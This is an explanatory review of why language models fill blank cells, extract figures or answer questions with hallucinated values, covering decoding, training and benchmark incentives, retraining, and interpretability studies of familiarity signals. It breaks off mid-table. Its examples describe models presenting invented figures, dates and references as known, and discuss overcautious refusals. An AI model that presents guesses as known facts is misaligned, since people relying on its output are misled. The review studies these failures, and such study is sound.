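# Hallucinated values from language models in unfamiliar or thin contexts: causes, detection and effects on data analysis

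## What counts as a gap, and what counts as a hallucinated value

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who work with data use such models to complete tables, pull figures out of reports, sort free-text comments into categories, or supply a number from memory. The output usually reads well, but sometimes it is hallucinated. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". An unsupported number in a spreadsheet column can be harder to notice than an unsupported claim in an essay, because it looks like the numbers around it.

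A small invented table shows the problem. It lists five districts, and two of the vaccination rates are blank.

| District | Province | Children under two | Clinics | Measles vaccination rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | North | 4,100 | 9 | 91% |
| Belmore | North | 3,800 | 8 | 88% |
| Corran | North | 4,000 | 8 | |
| Dunley | South | 1,200 | 1 | |
| Eastby | South | 2,900 | 4 | 74% |

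Corran's rate is 86%, and the district's annual health report gives it. Dunley's is 52%, but nobody has published that figure.

An analyst could use a model for four tasks. In cell filling, the analyst gives the model the table and asks for the two missing rates. In extraction, the model receives Corran's health report and returns the rate as a record. In labelling, it reads nurses' notes on missed appointments and labels each one "no vaccine in stock", "too far" or "refused". In recall, the analyst asks for Dunley's 2025 rate without providing a table or report.

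Alansari and Luqman write that hallucination is less frequent when the model selects from fixed options, as it does in labelling. This seems right for outlandish answers, but a nurse's note that reads only "did not come" supports none of the three labels. Unless the list includes a "cannot tell" option, the model has no correct label to return.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

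The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of this, using the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three.

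Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. With scores *u* and temperature τ, the probability of token *i* is

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ).

At τ = 1, the probabilities are unchanged. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At τ = 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

The same process applies to Dunley as to the song title. Suppose that after "Measles vaccination rate in Dunley, 2025:" the figure 84 has a probability of 0.12, 80 has 0.10 and 78 has 0.09, while "not known" has 0.03 and no other figure exceeds 0.05 (treating each figure as one token for simplicity). Greedy decoding writes 84%, which looks reasonable because it is close to the average of the three known rates, but is 32 points too high. The cell doesn't show that 84 had a probability of only 0.12. Even when there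 is no evidence for a figure, the procedure writes "not known" only if that is more probable than every number.

Lowering the temperature does not help. At 0.1, the same distribution would give 84 a probability of about 0.82, after raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling. An analyst who asked several times would usually see the same figure and might take the repetition as a sign that the figure is known, though the model has no more information about Dunley than before.

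A model's output can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, which amounts to greedy decoding and in principle gives the same text every time. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, set the temperature to zero and still got varying answers to identical legal questions, so they sampled each one ten times. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, saw one test case come out the same way in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite way in all three runs six days later. Some recent models don't let users choose the temperature. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed for that model, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

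### Stored knowledge and supplied context

A model's answer can draw on stored knowledge and supplied context. Stored knowledge is what the model can recall from training, and it is held in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Supplied context is everything in the request, such as instructions, examples, table rows and documents. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes only the context and the activations the network computes from it, not the weights.

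A model's stored knowledge ends at its training cutoff. Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5* lists a training data cutoff of January 2026 for a model released that June. That model can get a vaccination rate first published in March 2026 only from its context. Context length is rarely the obstacle now, since each of the four current models Anthropic lists accepts a million tokens. But a million tokens of health reports still provide no value for Dunley's cell if none of them mentions Dunley.

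The test, then, is whether the context answers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient when it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient, or thin. The paper's examples show that small details can make the difference. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but the context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Similarly, a report that gives the southern province's average as 71% is relevant to Dunley but does not establish Dunley's rate.

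A sufficient context can be wrong. If a misprint in Corran's report gave 68%, the context would still count as sufficient, because this definition is designed to be applied without knowing the true answer.

For data work, the test has to apply field by field. Joren and colleagues judge sufficiency for a whole question at once, whereas Mohammadi wrote three-part questions and supplied material for only some of the parts, which is closer to a record where the document contains seven of the ten fields.

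It is harder to tell whether a model's stored knowledge contains a fact, because nobody can look it up in the weights. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked the model each question several times with no documents attached, and counted the fact as known if the share of correct answers exceeded a threshold. The test is sensible, but it works only where someone already has the right answer.

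On this account, a blank cell in the table is a gap only if the report doesn't establish the value either. Dunley's rate is therefore a gap, but Corran's is not, because the report gives it.

### What makes a value hallucinated

Hallucination has no generally accepted definition, as Curran and colleagues note. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the changes in meaning that explain why. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the source text. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any statement the source did not support, even a true one. As people began to ask models questions without a source, the meaning shifted towards false statements about the world.

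The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one reading and not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination when judged against the passage but correct when judged against the world.

Definitions vary even for the standard subtypes of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text. Alansari and Luqman's survey uses "extrinsic" for output that can't be verified from the source but may be true, while Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality.

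For someone filling a table, a useful definition of a hallucinated value is a specific answer that neither the supplied context nor the model's stored knowledge supports, but that the model presents as if it were known. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

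A copying error is different from a hallucinated value. If the report gives 86% for Corran and the model records 68%, the value is wrong, but the report contains the right one, and anyone who compares the record with the report will find the error. Dunley's 84% can't be checked this way because there is no source page to compare it with.

A lucky guess counts as hallucinated. If Dunley's true rate had been 84%, the model would have had no better grounds for writing it. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) takes this view, and Sun and colleagues apply it in training. When neither the model nor the retrieved passages hold the answer, they rank "I don't know" above even the correct answer, because rewarding a correct guess may encourage speculation. Liu and colleagues disagree and count only false claims. Their definition is easier to measure because it only requires checking values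 against the truth. But that check catches copying errors along with wrong guesses and misses correct guesses, so an analyst can learn little from it about how the model will do on the next blank cell.

An estimate labelled as an estimate is not hallucinated either. "About 80%, estimated from the other districts" is imputation, the replacement of missing entries with estimated values, and its quality depends partly on why the entries are missing. Liu and colleagues likewise treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as separate claims. Mohammadi is stricter about vague hedges and counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim about X. In a table, a numeric cell has no room for "about", so the label is lost unless it has its own column.

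That loss of qualifiers also produces a borderline case, in which the source partly supports a value but is less exact than it. Mohammadi found models turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat statement that the required score is 6.5. A model might similarly record "85%" from a report that puts Corran "above 85%".

### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

A domain is unfamiliar when its subject, place, dataset or vocabulary was rare or absent in the training data. The same task can be familiar in one place and much less so in another. To test this, Curran and colleagues gave three models from late 2024 the same hundred legal problems, setting each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. The rate of hallucinated law varied by city.

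Crossing familiarity with sufficiency gives four situations, each with its own right response.

| | Sufficient context | Thin context |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar domain** | Take the value from the context, even if stored knowledge differs | Give a recalled value, marked as recalled, if the task allows it; otherwise leave the cell blank |
| **Unfamiliar domain** | Take the value from the context | Leave the cell blank |

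Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the domain is familiar but the context is thin. Joren and colleagues want the model to answer whenever context and stored knowledge together suffice, and Sun and colleagues treat "I don't know" as overcautious in such cases. Under Mohammadi's scoring, a fact added from memory is an error even when it is true. Either approach can be right, depending on what the column is for. A recalled figure contaminates a column that records what each district reported, but it is welcome in one that should hold the best available figure, as long as its origin is visible.

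A model may also lack a particular figure in a familiar domain. Its training data may cover a country's health system in detail but omit one district's rate, and then the answer should be a blank, as it should in an unfamiliar domain. Sun and colleagues account for this by sorting questions individually. For LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, between 26% and 42% of the questions in three standard test sets fell outside both the model's knowledge and the retrieved passages.

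How models behave in that situation depends heavily on the instructions. Mohammadi tested two small models on 30 cases. They made unsupported claims on 71% and 90% of the parts that the material did not cover. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short cut those rates to 0% and 6%. The study is a pilot and one author wrote all the cases, but the drop is too large for those limitations to explain.

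### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means leaving a value blank or stating that it is not known. Tests differ in what they count as abstention. The classifier prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts "I don't know" and "I am not sure", as well as answers that express high uncertainty or point out a flaw in the question. In a table, it is simpler to agree on one code for "not known" and count nothing else as abstention.

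Whether a blank is better than an answer depends on the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). Dunley's 84% has a 0.12 chance of being right, so its expected score is 0.12 − 0.88 × 3 = −2.52, and a blank is far better. If the figure from Corran's report has a 0.95 chance of being right, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, and it belongs in the table.

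This arithmetic works only if the 0.12 and the 0.95 are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Suppose a model fills 200 cells at 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, about 180 are right. If a check finds that only 130 are right, the real rate is 65%, and anyone who relied on the stated confidence would expect 20 errors and get 70. For figures, the check also needs a tolerance for counting a value as right, such as two percentage points, set before anyone looks at the results.

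A model's confidence can be estimated from its token probabilities, from a number it states when asked, or from how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, measured as response entropy. These estimates can disagree. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), summarizing earlier work, calls stated confidence unreliable.

Good calibration does not by itself keep hallucinated values out of a table. A model that assigns 12% confidence to a thousand figures like Dunley's, and gets 120 of them right, is perfectly calibrated. If it enters all thousand in the table without marking them as uncertain, 880 are wrong and the other 120 are right only by luck.

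## Why training favours a guess over a blank

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model with example answers and rewards so that it follows instructions. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages. They argue that pretraining produces false statements as a statistical by-product, even if the documents contain no errors, and that post-training fails to remove them because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

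### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument about pretraining with a task that looks easier than writing, which is deciding whether a statement is valid. They call it Is-It-Valid. Half the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible but wrong statements. If vaccination rates are whole percentages from 0 to 100, "Dunley's rate is 52%" is valid and the same sentence with any of the other 100 figures is an error. "I don't know" also counts as valid.

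A language model can double as a classifier for this task, since it assigns a probability to every statement. Let |E| be the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. A model that classifies badly under this rule must also write errors, and the inequality gives the minimum:

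err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the accepted statements' share of the training text and their share of the model's output.

An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of the possible errors and wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. Its misclassification rate is the average, 20%. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors make up more than 10% of the model's output. If δ is zero, rejected statements make up 30% of the output, as they do of the training text. Each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that 30%, and errors fill the rest.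 Errors therefore make up at least 40% of the output (twice the misclassification rate) minus the small correction |V|/|E|.

The proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, which favours the model because mistakes in real text would raise its error rate. The bound is useful only when wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones, as they do for a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. With a yes-or-no question, the correction cancels the whole bound, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

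The bound also requires δ to be small. If δ were large in a base model, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining makes that kind of improvement. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint: the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

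If the training text contained neither Dunley's rate nor any clue to it, the classifier could do no better than chance. Its misclassification rate would be one half, and with δ at zero, a base model asked for the rate would be wrong at least 1 − 2/100 = 98% of the time. In practice, few districts have rates near zero, and a district with one clinic probably does worse than its neighbours. A model can use these clues to beat chance, but they aren't enough to identify the rate as 52%.

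Some errors instead occur because the model is too weak to capture a pattern that does exist, and a better model removes them. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. But reasoning can't recover a figure that was never in the training text and can't be worked out from anything else.

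### Facts that occur once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, which anyone who holds the training data can calculate. A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, not counting any "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

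The idea goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. The next mention then has about a 20% chance of concerning someone who has not appeared at all. A calibrated base model asked about that person has to pick one of 365 dates and will almost always be wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts occur once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The people mentioned once are used only to estimate this rate. A model can memorise their birthdays, and the errors fall mostly on people missing from the data.

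The "about" matters for small collections. With N training examples, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For birthdays with sr = 0.20 and δ = 0, a million examples give a bound of only about 8%, and a hundred million give 18%. The bound is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate.

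The result assumes that users' questions come in the same proportions as the training examples. Data work often departs from that assumption unfavourably, because analysts ask more often about rarely documented values. Thousands of documents may repeat a country's vaccination rate, while a district's rate may appear in one annual report or none, and an analyst working on a table of districts asks only about the district rates.

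### Whether giving up calibration would help

The bound contains δ, so a model could avoid errors by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine that possibility within an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since the theory counts everything in the training data as true. They prove that a model that innovates almost always hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

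The proof assumes that true statements are rare, with at most K of them among a far larger number of unseen statements. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The chance that a particular unseen statement is true is then at most K divided by the number of unseen statements. If K is a million and there are a billion unseen statements, that chance is at most one in a thousand. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements therefore produces mostly false ones, and if it puts all its probability on a single new statement, that statement is almost certainly false. With these numbers, there is a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new output is false.

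One version of the 2024 bound weakened as the training data grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove this dependence on data size without adding an assumption, so more data does not help a model that keeps innovating at the same rate.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is too strong for much of what models write. A model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that no document contains. The assumption is more reasonable for an unpublished district figure, at least within the plausible range. The paper's experiment adds little support. Das and Srivastava trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rose together, but their judges decided only whether a text could pass as a review,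 not whether it was true.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to leave blanks. Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade responses on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with invented details.

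Right-or-wrong grading gives zero points for both a wrong answer and a blank, so a guess can never score worse than a blank. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 points on average, and even the guess of 84% for Dunley, which is 12% likely to be right, earns 0.12. If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses ranks higher.

If a correct answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess beats a blank on average only when its chance of being right is above t. A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at t = 0.5, so it is still better than a blank. At t = 0.75 its average falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and at t = 0.9 to −3, so a blank is better in both cases.

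Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold t in their instructions, as some national exams state their penalties. Without a stated threshold, a model that guesses readily scores best when penalties are small, and a cautious model scores best when they are large. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and score well at any penalty. They also want the rule built into mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Their argument is about incentives, and they ran no training experiment to test it.

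### Training a model to say "I don't know"

An earlier experiment showed the effect of such incentives on a small scale. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model that is now several generations old, by continuing its training on example questions with answers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how unfamiliar each question was to the model. For trivia questions, they sampled twelve answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones.

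They hypothesised that fine-tuning teaches the model a default guess. The model can connect a question with its answer only when the example is familiar. When the example is unfamiliar, the model can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, and it later falls back on that blind guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

A multiple-choice test shows the effect most clearly. One model was trained on questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Another was trained on a set in which the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as right answers. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal odds on all four letters, and the second towards equal odds on B and C.

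Kang and colleagues compared three ways of labelling the examples for the trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the unfamiliar examples relabelled as "I don't know", gave that response more often as familiarity fell. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore have to be attached to questions that the particular model can't answer, and the model needs some internal signal of unfamiliarity to make use of them.

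Rewards had the same effect as labels. In one version of the reinforcement learning experiment, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. This is right-or-wrong grading on a different scale, and the model guessed. In the other version, an abstention scored 0, and the model abstained more as questions became less familiar. Under that reward, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 60%, which makes it the penalty rule with t = 0.6.

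By the same logic, fine-tuning on completed tables would teach a model to fill every cell, including those for which it has no evidence. Later work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on new facts can lower hallucination at first and then raise it. Sun and colleagues have since developed a training method that extends the relabelling idea to questions that come with retrieved documents.

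### Knowledge and willingness to guess

If guessing depends on labels and rewards, two models with similar knowledge could differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that measures knowledge and guessing separately. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

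The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), dropped the questions that had become too easy. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rate estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but it is easy to misread as the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly.

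Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right, and a net score of 46. It must therefore be wrong on 22%, which makes its hallucination rate 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it is right on about 59% of questions and wrong on fewer than 5%. The table shows how the choice of penalty changes the comparison.

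| | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead by nine points under right-or-wrong grading but far behind with a penalty of 3. The last column is slightly unfair to it, since it might have left more questions unanswered if it had been told of the larger penalty. For someone filling a table with figures that are as hard to get right as these questions, the share of supplied answers that are wrong is more useful. It is about 24% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

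The lowest hallucination rate on the board is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. A model with that rate can't be wrong on more than 4% of all questions, even if it gets none right. If it got 45% right, it would be wrong on about 2%. But it would also leave more than half of the cells blank or only partly answered, and whether the fewer errors justify those gaps depends on what the table is for.

### How far retraining answers the statistical argument

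Invented references were once the best-known kind of hallucination. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models as part of a Stanford project that retested 50 published findings on 20 models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, but some other models still invent them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the best current models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero.

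The published literature shows the opposite trend. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. A Columbia University analysis, reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), found that the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026. Both trends can hold because papers take months to appear, many writers use older or weaker models, and more writers now use AI.

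References are close to arbitrary facts, since no rule connects an author with a title and a year. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will invent them, but invented references have nearly disappeared, which shows that developers can overcome this tendency. This is consistent with the theory. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would imitate its training text badly, so δ would be large, and post-training can push a model in the same direction. The singleton bound also excludes questions answered with "I don't know", so relabelling rare facts as "I don't know" lowers the singleton rate. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination even in a model that continues to innovate.

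Retraining can change Dunley's cell from 84% to a blank, but it can't supply the missing figure, 52%. Web search can fill a gap only if somebody has published the figure. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

The improvement is also uneven. Queen and Zou count a finding as expired when a fifth or less of the original effect remains, and invented references fall into that group. Hallucinations in niche domains and invented names of software packages have only weakened. This is probably because developers can easily check references against a catalogue, then find and penalise the failures, while an obscure district's vaccination rate is much harder to check.

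Using a model as the grader doesn't remove this difficulty. Kang and colleagues also trained reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and found that these too fall back on a default when the facts are unfamiliar. When all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it later rated unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were false. Training against such a grader would reward a model for answering 84% for Dunley.

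## How a model registers that a name or concept is unfamiliar

Kang and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" labels worked only because the model's internal computations differed between questions it could answer and questions it couldn't. Researchers in interpretability, the study of those computations, have since looked for that difference directly and found that a model usually registers whether a name is familiar before it writes the first word of its answer. But models often answer even when the name is unfamiliar, and a model that recognises a name may still lack the fact the user wants.

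### Directions for known and unknown names

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates the list at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents more properties than the list has entries.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that makes such a list easier to interpret. It converts the list x into a much longer one, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x as a sum of fixed directions:

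x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

Each entry of a, together with its direction d, is called a latent, and the latent fires when its entry is above zero. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the number of latents that fire. This pushes the autoencoder to describe each state with few latents, and many latents match a property that people can name.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for latents that track familiarity. They asked Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong; they discarded the cases in between. For each latent, they compared how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names. They selected the latents that separated the two groups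 best in their weakest category, so a latent that worked only for films would rank low. One selected latent fires on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the made-up player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these directions affect answers, the researchers steered the model by adding a large multiple of one direction to its activations. With the "unknown" direction added, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. With the "known" direction added, it gave a made-up answer about Wilson Brown, a name it normally refused to answer questions about, but refusals overall fell only slightly. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

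The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their directions changed refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the familiarity signal, which post-training then uses. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which use that attention to retrieve facts about the name.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, with 30 million features that play the role of latents. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened others, then checked the map by changing those features in the original model.

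Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the model simply continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". When it answered as an assistant which sport he plays, it replied with an apology and stated that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Michael Jordan's name activates other features, for known entities and known answers, which suppress the default ones, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated those features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

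A recognised name can also suppress the default refusal when the model doesn't have the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it responded that it couldn't confidently name one. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused.

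This explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the other interventions required large changes relative to the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published successful cases.

### From the signal to the answer

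Later studies find that models register unfamiliarity but reach different conclusions about how it affects the answer. Many report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the score separates the groups perfectly.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four small Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. Simple measures of internal activity separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 or more at every size. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused only twice and hedged once. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Gemma 2 2B's activations that perfectly separated real from invented entities. Adding this direction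 made the model refuse less often.

Steering can change how often some newer models refuse. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a single familiarity direction raised refusals from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered them from 73% to 0% for unknown ones (Brzezinka, 2026, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*).

However, successful steering doesn't prove that a model normally relies on the direction. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested Ferrando and colleagues' latents in Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering with the "unknown" latent raised abstention from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the latent to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

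They also compared common names with rare aliases, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state at the name from one prompt to the other recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the "known" latent recovered none. This makes it unlikely that one latent determines whether the model treats a name as familiar, though the whole internal state clearly carries the information that raises accuracy.

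Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the decision to answer develops inside ten open models. Some of their questions came with passages that lacked the answer, so the results also cover thin context. Just before the model wrote its first token, they took the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive difference indicates that the model will answer, and the sign matched the actual response 97.6% of the time. On average, the difference was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

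Not every model refuses by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B normally tries to answer. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training cutoff, nearly all of which mention a year. It refused none of the questions about obscure older facts, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. A model like Qwen3-1.7B might leave a missing 2026 figure blank but invent a missing figure for 1998.

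Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 35 billion parameters, far weaker than the best current ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old. Most of the questions were short and about a single name. None of these experiments traced what happens when one prompt mixes familiar and unfamiliar names, as a request to fill a table of forty rows and ten columns does.

### Invented concepts as a test

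Researchers can run behavioural tests on models whose internals they can't inspect, but it is hard to find questions that a model certainly can't answer. Jung and Gonen (2026) solved this in *PHANTOMBENCH* by inventing concepts to ask about. Because the concepts don't exist, any specific description of one is hallucinated, and researchers don't need an answer key to identify it.

Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real terms and names to make plausible ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded every candidate that appeared there, which left 62,411. They tested 23 models, six on the full set and the rest on smaller subsets. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and every response that didn't counted as hallucinated. The table shows hallucination rates for four of the tested models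 on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
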